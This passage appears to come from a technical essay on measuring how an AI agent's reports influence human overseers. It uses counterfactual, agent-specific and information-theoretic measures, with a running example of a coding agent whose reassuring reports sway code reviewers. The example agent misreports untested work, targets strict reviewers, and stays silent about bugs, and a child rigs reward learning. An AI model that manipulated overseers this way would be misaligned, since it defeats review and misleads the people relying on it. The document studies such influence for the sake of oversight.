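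One could also test the same reviewer many times. If she approved every change that came with reassurance and rejected every change that came without it, it would be reasonable to conclude that she needed the reassurance on Tuesday too. This assumes that she responds the same way over time. Tian and Pearl think such an assumption is reasonable for a patient's genes but less so for economic systems, where outside influences keep changing. A reviewer's mood and workload seem closer to the economic case. And if she approved 80% of changes with reassurance and 40% of those without it, the company still couldn't be sure whether she needed it on Tuesday.

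### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued for decades that statisticians rely too much on counterfactuals. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he accepts that structural causal models work well for questions about the effects of causes, but says that for the causes of effects "there are too many ambiguities".

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) equates this distinction with the one between type-level and token causation. A company deciding whether to ban reassuring reports is asking about the effects of causes, and needs only to forecast approvals with and without them. It would reach the same decision for either population in the table. But when the company asks whether Tuesday's report caused Tuesday's approval, it already knows what the agent sent and what the reviewer decided, so it has no event left to forecast. It is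 unsure only whether the first caused the second, and no observation of that review could show what she would have decided without the report.

Part of the dispute is about whether there is any fact for better data to reveal. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces the disagreement to Pearl's view that any probabilistic causal model can be meaningfully turned into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables. Dawid denies this. For him, as in Beckers's nondeterministic models, there may be no hidden fact about what Tuesday's reviewer would have done without the report.

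Dawid and Musio describe a stochastic model for such cases, in which the actual and imagined worlds share some background facts and the remaining randomness is independent in each. Suppose the two worlds share nothing that distinguishes this reviewer from any other. Her approval after reassurance is then independent of what she would have done without it, so PN is the general rejection rate with no report, 0.6. If the worlds instead share her bar for approval, which determines both decisions, PN is 0.5. Other links between the worlds can give values up to 0.75. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) gives efficient estimators for PN under either monotonicity or a conditional independence assumption, but acknowledges that both may fail in practice.

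Dawid and Musio call the choice of what the worlds share "a matter of imagination rather than science". Their example is the American states that sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, claiming that earlier warnings would have saved lives. If people had stopped smoking and lived longer, their care might have cost the states more. To make sense of the claim for damages, a court has to imagine people who live exactly as long as they did but in better health, even though smoking affects how long people live. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) builds the choice of what the worlds share into the mathematics, allowing any degree of sharing from fully independent worlds to fully synchronised ones. An analyst still has to make that choice, but can state it openly.

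If the overseer is an AI, the company can rerun it with the same random numbers and a different report. This shows what that particular program would have done, but the agent's measured influence can then depend on a coding detail that has no effect on how often the overseer approves anything. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves if the number is below the approval rate for the report it received. Reruns would then give a PN of 0.5. If the program instead approved reassured changes on numbers below 0.8 and unreported ones on numbers above 0.6, the approval rates would be the same, but reruns would give a PN of 0.75.

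The main reply to Dawid is that people have to answer such questions anyway. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court allowed that the highest dose might be able to cause the disease, but did not find that the drug had caused it in either of the two women whose cases it examined closely. A statistician who refused to discuss what would have happened to those two women without the drug couldn't address whether it had caused their diabetes. The same problem arises when a customer seeks compensation because an agent talked a reviewer into approving a faulty release.

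Dawid and Musio agree that attribution needs counterfactuals. They object to treating the answer as precise, and they seem right. The bounds hold up reasonably well against this objection because they depend on approval rates that other people can check. They may even settle a case, as with the minimum of 0.71 from the lottery and logs together. But a court that needs a verdict may still lack the evidence for one, and Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the analysis gives only "between 0.4 and 0.8".

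### Effects that pass through the overseer

Overseers often work with an agent over many steps, and the outcome that matters may come well after any single approval. An agent's action can affect that outcome both directly, for example by putting a bug in the code, and indirectly, by changing what the overseer does next. A measure of influence on the overseer has to separate the indirect effect from the direct one.

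The standard tool is the path-specific effect, which measures how changing an action would affect an outcome through only some of the causal paths between them. The analyst chooses those paths and treats the others as if the action had stayed the same. Researchers have also used path-specific effects to design training objectives for AI agents.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system looks at the patient's state and proposes a treatment, C. A clinician sees both the state and the proposal, and either accepts the proposal or overrides it with another treatment. Suppose the patient does badly. The total counterfactual effect of proposing treatment E instead is how much that would have changed the probability of a good outcome. A large effect doesn't show that E is the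 better treatment, because proposing E might have helped only by prompting the clinician to override it with something else.

To find the part of the effect that runs through the clinician, we let the clinician respond to proposal E but give the patient C unless the clinician overrides it. This path-specific effect works for a single decision but has problems over several rounds. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's proposals and take over whenever the patient becomes critical. Treatment E would have changed the patient's later condition, and therefore when the clinician took over. But the path-specific effect blocks the route from treatment to condition, so it is zero. If we unblock that route, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

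Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid both results by comparing three worlds:

1. The AI proposes E, and everyone responds naturally from then on. We record what the clinician does at each later step.
2. The AI proposes C, as it really did. We record what the AI does at each later step.
3. The AI proposes C, the clinician takes the actions recorded in world 1, and the AI takes those recorded in world 2. We look at the patient's outcome.

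The clinician-specific effect is the probability of a good outcome in world 3 minus the actual outcome, which is 0 if the patient died. In general, an agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect that flows through a chosen set of decision-makers, who may be people or AI systems.

Suppose the coding agent sends the reviewer a reassuring report on Monday about a change with a bug in it. The reviewer skips a long test, the agent does no further checks on Tuesday, and the bug goes live. If the report had been plain, the reviewer would have run the test and the agent would have made its own check on Tuesday. In world 3, the report is reassuring and the agent makes no check, but the reviewer runs the test anyway. If the test by itself would have caught the bug, the reviewer-specific effect is 1. If only the agent's check would have caught it, the effect is 0, even though a plain report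 would have prevented the faulty release in either case.

### The sepsis simulation

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the measure in a patient simulator. Each patient has four vital signs and, in 20% of cases, diabetes. The AI proposes one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, and a simulated clinician may override the proposal. Both try to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or get an earlier discharge. The researchers trained the clinician's policy on the simulator's true probabilities and the AI's on slightly altered ones, in which antibiotics work better and vasopressors work worse, so that the clinician would have some reason to disagree with the AI. A trust parameter sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's proposals, and higher values mean fewer overrides.

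For each trust level, the researchers collected 100 runs in which treatment failed. They looked for alternative single actions, by either the AI or the clinician, that would have given at least a 0.8 probability of success. They found 9,197 and estimated each counterfactual effect from 100 samples. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, a change in the clinician's actions could have produced nearly all the benefit of a better proposal without any change in the AI's own conduct.

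The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. This is the right result, since none of the effect can pass through a clinician who never overrides the AI. The path-specific measure was still positive then. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the agent-specific measure could therefore reveal how far a clinician trusts an AI system. The 40% figure, however, covers only actions that the researchers selected because changing them would very probably have rescued a failed treatment, so it isn't the share of all AI proposals that work through the clinician. The clinician was also a program whose trust was the same in every state, but a real clinician might trust the AI with routine cases and watch it closely when the patient is in danger.

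### One hidden order

Agent-specific effects are not identifiable in general. To compute the clinician-specific effect for a recorded case, we need to know what the clinician would have done after a proposal the AI never made, and how the same patient would then have responded. The record contains neither. Even the average effect is unidentifiable once the outcome is more than one step away, because the calculation needs two values of the patient's next condition. The clinician reacts to the value it would have had under E, while the outcome follows from the value it had under C, and no experiment lets us observe both in the same patient.

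The researchers get around this by assuming noise monotonicity. Each variable in the model has a single numerical background factor, called its noise term. The analyst orders the variable's possible values and assumes that, for any fixed values of its recorded causes, increasing the noise term never produces a value lower in the order. If the noise terms are also independent of one another, ordinary observational data are enough to determine every agent-specific effect.

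The reviewer's bar is a noise term of this kind, because a higher bar can only move a decision towards rejection, whichever report she reads. Noise monotonicity therefore excludes the suspicious reviewers and gives a PN of 0.5 when the comparison is with no report. Noise monotonicity implies ordinary monotonicity for a variable with two values, but the analyst has to choose how to order the values when there are more than two.

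That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a reviewer can approve a change, ask for changes or reject it. If she reads a reassuring report, she approves with probability 0.5. With no report, she approves with probability 0.2, asks for changes with probability 0.3 and rejects with probability 0.5. She has just approved a change after reading a reassuring report. What would she have done without the report?

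| Assumed order | Would still have approved | Would have asked for changes | Would have rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, ask for changes, reject | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Approve, reject, ask for changes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The approval data fit both orders equally well. The order in the top row looks more natural, because asking for changes seems to lie between approving and rejecting. But the other order suits some reviewers, who reject a change when they are too busy to comment on it and ask for changes only when they have thought hard about it. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model with noise monotonicity can match the observed behaviour of any system of the kind they study. Noise monotonicity is therefore easy to apply as an assumption, but no observed frequencies could show it to be false.

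The researchers also used a simpler environment, where they knew the true causal model, to test what happens when the order is wrong. Six agents move across a small graph and try to end up spread evenly over its last three points. The researchers took 500 failed runs, selected 854 alternative actions and calculated the correct effects for every possible group of other agents. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies did little harm. Wrong orders could produce large errors, but exactly reversing the correct order did little harm, which makes sense because a reversal leaves the same responses paired with each other.

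In the sepsis simulator, the researchers didn't know the true causal model, so they tried five more sets of orders, chosen at random. The overall pattern held each time, with the clinician-specific effect falling as trust rose. This is good evidence for the trend but weaker evidence about any one patient, because there were no correct values to compare with the estimates, and errors for individual patients can cancel out in an average. A hospital could probably use the trend to find out whether its clinicians rely too heavily on an AI system, but a family asking about one death needs the individual figure.

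### Dividing the effect

A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), tries to explain where an action's total effect comes from. It considers a simulated sepsis patient whose treatment fails. At step 10 the clinician follows the AI's recommendation. If the clinician had overridden it and used vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82.

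We can split the increase in the probability of success from 0, the actual failure, to 0.82 into two parts. First, we keep the treatment at step 10 as it was, but have the clinician and the AI take the later actions they would have taken after the override. This raises the probability from 0 to about 0.374. Then we also change the treatment at step 10, which raises it by a further 0.446. So 45.6% of the effect runs through the later decisions and 54.4% through the patient's condition.

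The percentages depend on the order in which we make the changes. If we changed the treatment before the later actions, the two parts would still add up to 0.82, but their sizes might differ. Triantafyllou and colleagues find that the effect through the agents and the effect through the patient don't generally add up to the total when both start from what actually happened. They therefore measure the patient's part in reverse, as the amount of improvement that would disappear if the change of treatment had not affected the patient's condition. The two parts then add up to the total, but a hospital could reasonably ask why the agents' part should come first.

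They then divide the agents' part among the individual agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each agent's share is the average change in the effect when that agent is added, taken over every order in which the agents could be added one at a time. Unlike the responsibility scores based on Halpern and Pearl's definition, the shares always add up to the effect they divide.

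The averaging can hide whether one safeguard would have been enough or both were needed. If either the reviewer's long test or the agent's own check would have caught the bug that went live, the Shapley value gives each of them a share of 1/2. The shares are the same if the bug was so obscure that only the test and the check together would have exposed it. If either was enough, the company can prevent the next such bug by making sure that the reviewer always runs the test. If both were needed, the agent would also have to make its check.

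## What do average and information-based measures of influence capture?

A company setting rules for its agent needs to know how the agent's reports affect approvals across many reviews. Randomizing the reports can measure this effect without assuming what a particular reviewer would otherwise have done. But there are several ways to turn the results into a number, and an agent that reassures nearly every reviewer can have a lot of influence by one measure and almost none by another.

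The simplest number is the average effect:

P(C = approve | do(R = reassuring)) − P(C = approve | do(R = none))

In the approval case, the average effect is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the company switched 1,000 reviews from silence to reassurance, it should expect about 400 more approvals. The sign of the average effect shows whether the reports make reviewers more or less likely to approve. Its value doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses to reassure. Silence is only one possible alternative to reassurance, but it is enough for comparing the measures.

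### Counting influence in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a decision that is certain has none. If the probability of approval is p, the uncertainty is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The mutual information between the report and the decision is the average drop in uncertainty about the decision when we learn which report the agent sent:

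I(R; C) = H(C) − H(C | R)

Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between silence and reassurance. Reviewers then approve 60% of changes, so the uncertainty about their decision is H(0.6) = 0.971 bits. It falls to 0.722 bits if we learn that the agent gave a reassuring report and stays at 0.971 bits if the agent was silent. The average over the two cases is 0.846 bits, so the report carries about 0.12 bits of information about the decision. If the agent instead reassures 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.7299 − 0.7244, or about 0.005 bits.

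| Reviews with reassurance | Approvals per 1,000 | Average effect | Mutual information (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 0.4 | 0.1245 | 0.1246 |
| 90% | 760 | 0.4 | 0.0482 | 0.1246 |
| 99% | 796 | 0.4 | 0.0054 | 0.1246 |

If the agent had always stayed silent, there would have been 400 approvals per 1,000. The agent in the bottom row therefore adds 396 approvals, nearly twice as many as the coin-tossing agent, but its mutual information is less than a twentieth as large. Mutual information depends on variation in what the agent does, so it is zero for an agent that reassures every reviewer, and a company that used it to look for persuasive agents would miss that agent.

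Channel capacity, in the last column, is the highest mutual information the agent could reach by changing how often it sends each report. Here the best mix is about 52% reassurance. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes mutual information as the factual influence and capacity as the potential influence. The difference between the two grows if the agent could also warn of a bug. A warning would take the reviewer's credence to 0.2, so 20% of reviewers would still approve. The option to warn would more than double the agent's capacity, to 0.278 bits, even if it has never sent a warning. The agent would reach that capacity by sending warnings and reassurance equally often.

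In reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), empowerment is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what happens next. An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks out situations in which its choices could make the most difference. Channel capacity is hard to estimate from an agent's ordinary behaviour. If the agent reassures its overseer in 99% of reviews, it stays silent in only about ten of every 1,000, and an approval rate estimated from ten reviews could easily be wrong by 0.15. The average effect is hard to estimate for the same reason, which is a good reason to decide by lottery when the agent reassures.

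Mutual information therefore describes what the agent did, specifically how closely decisions followed its changes of report, while capacity describes what it could do. The average effect also describes potential, since it gives the result of a switch that the agent may never make. But the company can use it to calculate what happened, by multiplying 0.4 by the 990 reviews in which the agent gave reassurance to get the 396 extra approvals.

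### Scoring a message or a situation

Some researchers use influence as a training reward, which requires a score for each action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing one another's behaviour in simple games. For a message r, the reward is:

D( P(c | r) ‖ Σ P(r′) P(c | r′) )

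D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The first distribution is the listener's response to the actual message. The second is its average response over all the messages the speaker might have sent, weighted by how often the speaker sends each one. The reward therefore measures how far this message moved the listener from its average response to this speaker.

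When the coding agent tosses a coin to decide whether to reassure reviewers, its reward is 0.132 bits for a reassuring report and 0.117 for silence. The average is 0.1245 bits, which is again the mutual information, as Jaques and colleagues prove. When the agent reassures reviewers 99% of the time, its reward is 0.00007 bits for a reassuring report and 0.54 for silence. Silence gets the larger reward because reviewers' usual behaviour already includes the effect of near-constant reassurance. The reward also doesn't distinguish the direction of influence, so an agent can earn it by talking reviewers out of approvals.

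An agent trained on this reward has a reason to vary what it does. In a game where players collected apples, Jaques and colleagues found that an agent had learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. The other players could then tell from its movements whether there were apples they couldn't see.

"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" accepts that one agent might influence another's actions in an uncooperative way, but argues that messages don't have this problem. The listener can ignore a message and learns only from its own rewards in the game, so it will respond only to messages that help it. This argument is convincing for the players in the game, but much less so for a reviewer who moves from 0.4 to 0.8 because a report claims that everything is safe, and who may not find out for months whether the claim was true. In a later version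 of the method, each agent estimates its own influence using a network it has trained to predict the other agents. A company that used this version would be relying on the agent's own model of its reviewers to measure the agent's influence on them.

Causal action influence scores a situation instead of a message. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for robots, which can move an object only when they are close enough to touch it. The score is the mutual information between the robot's action and the object's next state, given the current situation, with every possible action equally likely. In a simulation of a robot arm, it distinguished moments when the arm could affect an object from those when it couldn't, with a performance of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Situation-Dependent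 Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a reward, based on the same kind of measure, for influence over other agents' next states.

For the company's reviewers as a whole, with silence and reassurance equally likely, causal action influence is 0.12 bits. The measure is more informative when the situation includes who is reviewing. If the agent chooses between a plain and a reassuring report, the score is 0 for the lenient reviewers in the logs, because they approve after either one. The score is 0.40 bits for the strict reviewers, who approve 60% of the time after reassurance and never after a plain report. From these scores, the company would learn which reviews need a second reviewer.

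Seitzer and colleagues' measure of influence doesn't show whether the agent did anything in a given situation. They point out that a robot arm next to an object gets the same score whether it pushes the object or moves away.

The size of the score also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If "no message" and "an empty message" count as separate actions, each of the three actions gets a probability of one third, and the score falls from 0.1245 to 0.109. With nine wordings of reassurance and one silence, it falls to 0.048. The score therefore fails the test of harmless redescription. Ordinary mutual information passes, because the two versions of silence split the probability that silence had before. Seitzer and colleagues mainly wanted to determine whether the agent has any influence at all, and they prove that the choice of probabilities doesn't affect that answer as long as every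 action has a nonzero probability.

*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the score to train a four-legged robot to push boxes. It considers only velocities near the robot's current one, because the robot can't change speed instantly. An analyst has no similar physical limit for working out which reports a writing agent could have sent.

### When the agent picks its audience

In the company's logs, the agent sent reassuring reports mostly to strict reviewers, and reviewers approved less often after reassuring reports than after plain ones. The mutual information between report and decision is 0.014 bits, but the agent's targeting distorted the association this measures. Two measures are meant to correct for that distortion.

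Janzing and colleagues treat each arrow in a causal diagram as a wire, and define its strength as the effect of cutting it. The cut end still needs some input, so they feed it values drawn at random in the usual proportions. For the company, this means shuffling the 1,000 reports and dealing them out again without regard to who is strict. If Z is the type of reviewer, the strength of the arrow from report to decision is:

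Σ P(r, z, c) log₂ [ P(c | r, z) / Σ P(r′) P(c | r′, z) ]

Shuffling makes no difference to lenient reviewers. Half the strict reviewers now get reassurance, so strict reviewers' approval rate falls from 48% to 30%, and total approvals fall from 740 to 650. The arrow strength, which compares each reviewer's actual response with the response after shuffling, is 0.162 bits. It measures how much the pattern of decisions depended on which reviewers got which reports.

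Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, start from the way hydrologists put dye in a river to see where the water goes. Two reviewers who read the same report may make matching decisions, and their decisions then share information, but none has flowed from one reviewer to the other. To isolate the flow, Ay and Polani replace observed probabilities with the probabilities that follow an intervention:

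Σ P(r) P(c | do(r)) log₂ [ P(c | do(r)) / Σ P(r′) P(c | do(r′)) ]

This flow is the mutual information the company would find if it sent the same mix of reports by lottery. Ay and Polani also define a version that sets, or "imposes", other variables. For the logs, we can impose reviewer type and measure the flow within each type.

| Measure, applied to the logs | Bits | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
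| Mutual information | 0.014 | Logged decisions after each report |
| Information flow | 0.073 | Decisions after each report, if a lottery assigned them |
| Information flow, imposing reviewer type | 0.111 | Decisions after each report, within each type |
| Arrow strength | 0.162 | Logged decisions with decisions after a reshuffle |

The last three measures are all causal, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. The company could reasonably use the second row to predict what a lottery would show, and the last row to judge how much the agent gained by targeting its reports.

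Logs alone may not be enough to calculate any of these three. Suppose the agent's report and an automatic test summary always agree, because both state the same test result, and the reviewer's decision always matches them. She might follow the report and ignore the summary, or she might follow both when they agree and toss a coin when they conflict. The logs would be identical in either case, because the documents never conflict. Ay and Polani work through a network with this structure. With the summary imposed, the flow from the report is 1 bit in the first case and 0.31 bits in the second. The company would have to make the documents disagree to find out which case applies.

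### Effects that cancel, combine or repeat

Reassurance can change many decisions and still have an average effect of zero. Suppose it raises the approval rate from 40% to 80% among trusting reviewers and lowers it from 80% to 40% among suspicious ones, and the two groups are the same size. Overall, 60% approve with or without reassurance. The average effect is 0, and so are the mutual information, the information flow and the capacity if we look only at reports and decisions. Yet in 1,000 reviews, switching from silence to reassurance would change at least 400 decisions. An agent that learned to tell the groups apart could reassure only the trusting reviewers and raise approvals from 600 to 800.

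In this case, arrow strength is 0.12 bits if the model includes the two groups and 0 if it leaves them out. Describing the reviewers in more detail can also raise arrow strength for the logs, from 0.162 to 0.30 bits if the model includes each reviewer's exact bar instead of just "strict" or "lenient". Arrow strength therefore fails the first of the earlier tests, which requires fixed variables, until somebody decides how much detail about the reviewers belongs in the model.

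Averages can also hide changes in belief. If a report moves half the reviewers from a credence of 0.5 to 0.9 and the other half from 0.5 to 0.1, the average credence stays at 0.5, but mutual information would detect the change. Janzing and colleagues make the general point that a difference in averages captures no other change in a distribution.

Two messages can also matter only in combination. Suppose the coding agent's report names the build it wants released, A or B, and the security agent's report names the build it scanned. The reviewer approves if and only if the two match. If each agent chooses A or B by an independent fair coin toss, the approval rate is 0.5 whichever build a given report names. Each report therefore has an average effect of zero and carries no information about the decision by itself, but together they determine the decision and carry 1 bit of information about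 it. The same results hold for an "exclusive or" rule, under which the reviewer approves if and only if the two differ.

The average effect of zero also depends on the coding agent naming A and B equally often. If the coding agent names A 90% of the time, the security agent raises the probability of approval from 0.1 to 0.9 by naming A instead of B. Its average effect is then 0.8, even though the reviewer's rule hasn't changed. In the coin-toss version, each report's information flow is 0 bits if we leave the other report alone and 1 bit if we impose it. Arrow strength is 1 bit for each report and also 1 bit for both together.

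Repetition has the opposite effect. Janzing and colleagues describe a message sent in several copies to a receiver that follows the majority. With three copies, cutting any one of them changes nothing, so each arrow has a strength of 0. Cutting two gives 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. As with the responsibility scores, repetition hides an agent's influence unless the company scores its messages together.

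### Do axioms single out one measure?

Janzing and colleagues didn't choose arrow strength only because it handles such examples. They first list five properties that a measure of causal strength should have:

- P0: If a set of arrows has zero strength, the causal diagram without those arrows can still account for the statistical dependences in the data.
- P1: If the report is the decision's only cause in the diagram, and nothing else connects them, the strength of the arrow equals their mutual information.
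- P2: The strength depends only on how the decision responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are jointly distributed.
- P3: The strength is at least the mutual information between report and decision given the decision's other direct causes.
- P4: If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

The two builds rule out the average effect under P0, since each report has an average effect of zero but the reviewer's decisions cannot be explained without both reports. The logs rule out both versions of information flow. The plain version gives 0.073 bits, less than the 0.111 that P3 requires. The version that imposes reviewer type violates P2. Suppose each report is written first, and a scheduler then sends most of the reassuring reports to strict reviewers. The joint distribution and each reviewer's response are the same as in the logs, but the flow is now 0.198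 bits instead of 0.111.

Arrow strength satisfies all five postulates, but so do other measures. Janzing and colleagues show that it is the sum of the mutual information in P3, which is 0.111 bits for the logs, and a correction of 0.051 bits for correlation between the causes. Doubling the correction gives a different measure, with a total of 0.21 bits. This measure still satisfies every postulate, because the correction is never negative, depends only on what P2 allows, and is zero in the situation P1 describes. The postulates therefore exclude some measures without selecting one. P1 also requires influence to be measured as an amount of information, and a company that wants to count extra approvals has no reason to accept that. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates, and they say that the right choice of measure may depend on its purpose.

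*Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (Chaves, Luft and colleagues, 2014) uses P3 to find a minimum for causal strength when hidden factors affect both cause and effect. Suppose the company randomly instructs the agent to reassure reviewers or stay silent, and the agent sometimes disobeys for reasons of its own. If reviewers approve 76% of changes when the instruction was to reassure and 44% when it was to stay silent, the instruction carries 0.079 bits about the decision. Provided the instruction affects reviewers only through the report, the arrow from report to decision must have a strength of at least 0.079 bits. The same minimum holds for any other measure that satisfies P3.

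In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2021), Janzing, Blöbaum and other new co-authors point out that arrow strengths don't divide an outcome among its causes, though the 2013 measure was never meant to do this. The strengths add up to 2 bits for the two builds, even though the decision has only 1 bit of uncertainty, and to 0 for the three copies.

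Their alternative, the intrinsic causal contribution, expresses the decision as a function of all the background factors in the model. It measures how far knowing each factor would reduce uncertainty about the decision, and uses the Shapley value to assign each factor a share of that uncertainty. For the coin-tossing agent and evenly spread bars, the agent's choice contributes 0.26 bits and the reviewer's bar 0.71, which together account for the full 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

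An agent's intrinsic contribution excludes influence that it only passes on from its inputs. Suppose the agent reassures the reviewer exactly when the automatic tests pass, which is half the time, and otherwise stays silent. The arrow from report to decision still has a strength of 0.12 bits, but the agent's intrinsic contribution is 0, and the 0.26 bits are now attributed to the tests. This seems fair to an agent that only relays results, but it does not account for the agent's ability to misreport them. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the driver of a bank's money transporter has a great deal of influence over the bank's revenue, because the driver could steal the money, but hardly features in an explanation of last year's figures.

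The new measure divides up the outcome properly, but if the analyst leaves the tests out of the model, it attributes everything the agent relayed to the agent. The agent's contribution also depends on how each reviewer would respond to each report, which a lottery can't determine. For the coin-tossing agent and the earlier population in which reassurance wins over 60% of reviewers and puts off 20%, the contribution is 0.46 bits instead of 0.26.

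## Influenced compared with what?

In the company's lottery, reassurance has an effect of 0.4 compared with silence and 0.3 compared with a plain report. Both figures are correct, so a bigger lottery wouldn't help anyone choose between them. But if a customer sues over a faulty release, the customer will prefer 0.4 and the agent's supplier will prefer 0.3, and each side will have to defend its comparison as well as its number.

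Some philosophers think that every causal claim contains such a comparison, even if it is unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes Jonathan Schaffer's version, in which causation relates four things: "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". On this view, "the report caused the approval" is as incomplete as "Leeds is further north". Suppose Tuesday's reviewer has a bar of 0.45. Sending a reassuring report rather than no report caused her to approve rather than reject, because silence would have left her at 0.4. But sending it rather than a plain report didn't, because the plain report would have brought her to 0.5 and she would still have approved. These claims seem to conflict only if we leave out what the reassuring report is being compared with.

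Stating the contrast for the effect also helps. In the two-tab review, sending reassurance rather than a plain report caused the overseer to approve at 9.05 rather than 9.10, but it didn't cause her to approve rather than reject. Lewis had to decide whether a difference in timing was big enough to count. On Schaffer's view both claims are true, and a company that cares only about approvals can ignore the one about timing.

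Somebody still has to choose the contrasts. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, holds that causal claims are sensitive to context. He quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that asking what caused an explosion means asking what made the difference between this case and others, within a certain range, where nothing exploded. Lawyers often choose the range by asking what the law required. The owners of a ship called the Empire Jamaica sent it to sea without properly licensed officers, and it collided while its pilot, who was unlicensed but generally competent, was napping. Sending the ship out caused the collision compared with keeping it in port, but probably not compared with sending it out lawfully, since a licence wouldn't have kept the pilot awake. The lawyers' method gives no answer for the reassuring report unless the company has a rule about what its agent may send.

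A causal claim can lack a truth value when its contrast is vague. Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, compares the actual cause with a whole class of alternatives and finds causation well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives have the right relation to the alternative effects. Suppose we compare reassurance with "anything less", meaning a plain report or silence. Among the lottery's reviewers who approved after reassurance, half have bars of 0.4 or lower and would have approved after either alternative. Another 37.5% have bars above 0.5 and would have rejected after either. The remaining 12.5% would have approved after a plain report and rejected after silence, so whether reassurance caused their approval has no answer until we split the class.

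### Five possible baselines

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent sends a reassuring report about a change without having tested the part that updates customer records. The report brings the reviewer's credence to 0.8. The table compares that credence with five baselines, using invented figures. She was more confident on Monday because she hadn't yet heard from a colleague about an outage that followed a similar change.

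| Baseline | What it means for Tuesday | Her credence | Influence of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The agent sends nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Earlier state | What she thought on Monday evening | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Default policy | The agent follows its standard settings and sends a plain report | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Honest report | The agent admits that it hasn't tested that part | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Natural development | The company never adopted the agent, so she has spent the past year reading code herself | 0.25 | 0.55 |

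Silence is the easiest baseline to test, since the company can withhold reports at random. But if an agent hides a bug by sending nothing, it matches the baseline, so its measured influence is zero. The agent's silence about a bug in the earlier case had an influence of 0.5 compared with an honest warning, which would have left the reviewer at 0.2 instead of 0.7.

Carroll and colleagues explain why the overseer's earlier state is a poor baseline, even though it is easy to record. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many of the changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. If the agent had sent nothing on Tuesday, the reviewer would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.4 because of her colleague's warning, and this baseline would wrongly give the agent an influence of −0.2. The baseline would be worse as a target for the agent, because a company that penalised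 it for any change since Monday would give it a reason to cancel out the warning and bring the reviewer back to 0.6.

With a default policy, the company compares the agent with a rule that specifies what to send in each situation. This works for a long series of reviews as well as for one, but the result depends on who writes the rule. Suppose the supplier's standard settings send a reassuring report nine times in ten and a plain one otherwise. The average baseline credence is then 0.77, and the influence of Tuesday's report falls to 0.03. The company therefore needs an independent reason to trust the default before using it as a baseline.

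Of the five comparisons, only the one with the overseer's natural development captures how a year of working with the agent has changed her. Carroll and colleagues discuss attempts to estimate such "natural shifts" for people who use recommender systems, and they ask whether having no recommender would mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's system or no platform at all. A code reviewer without this agent might likewise have had another firm's agent, or a junior colleague who wrote the reports. Once the company had decided what to give reviewers instead, it could estimate the average effect by withholding the agent from half of them for a year. The natural course may not be a good one, however. Carroll and colleagues point out that people might have become more polarised without the system, and a reviewer without an agent might have become so tired that she approved everything.

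### The envelope

AI researchers have also used baselines to design an agent's goals, so that the agent gains nothing from certain kinds of influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that has to learn what to maximise while it is acting. If it learns from a person, it may do better by steering what that person tells it.

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The banker goal is worth 10 points and the doctor goal 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and they call such a learning process riggable. The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses 1 point whichever goal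 is right, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the expected result is the same whatever policy the agent follows, starting from any point in its history. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on the environment, so that the agent's experience serves purely as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

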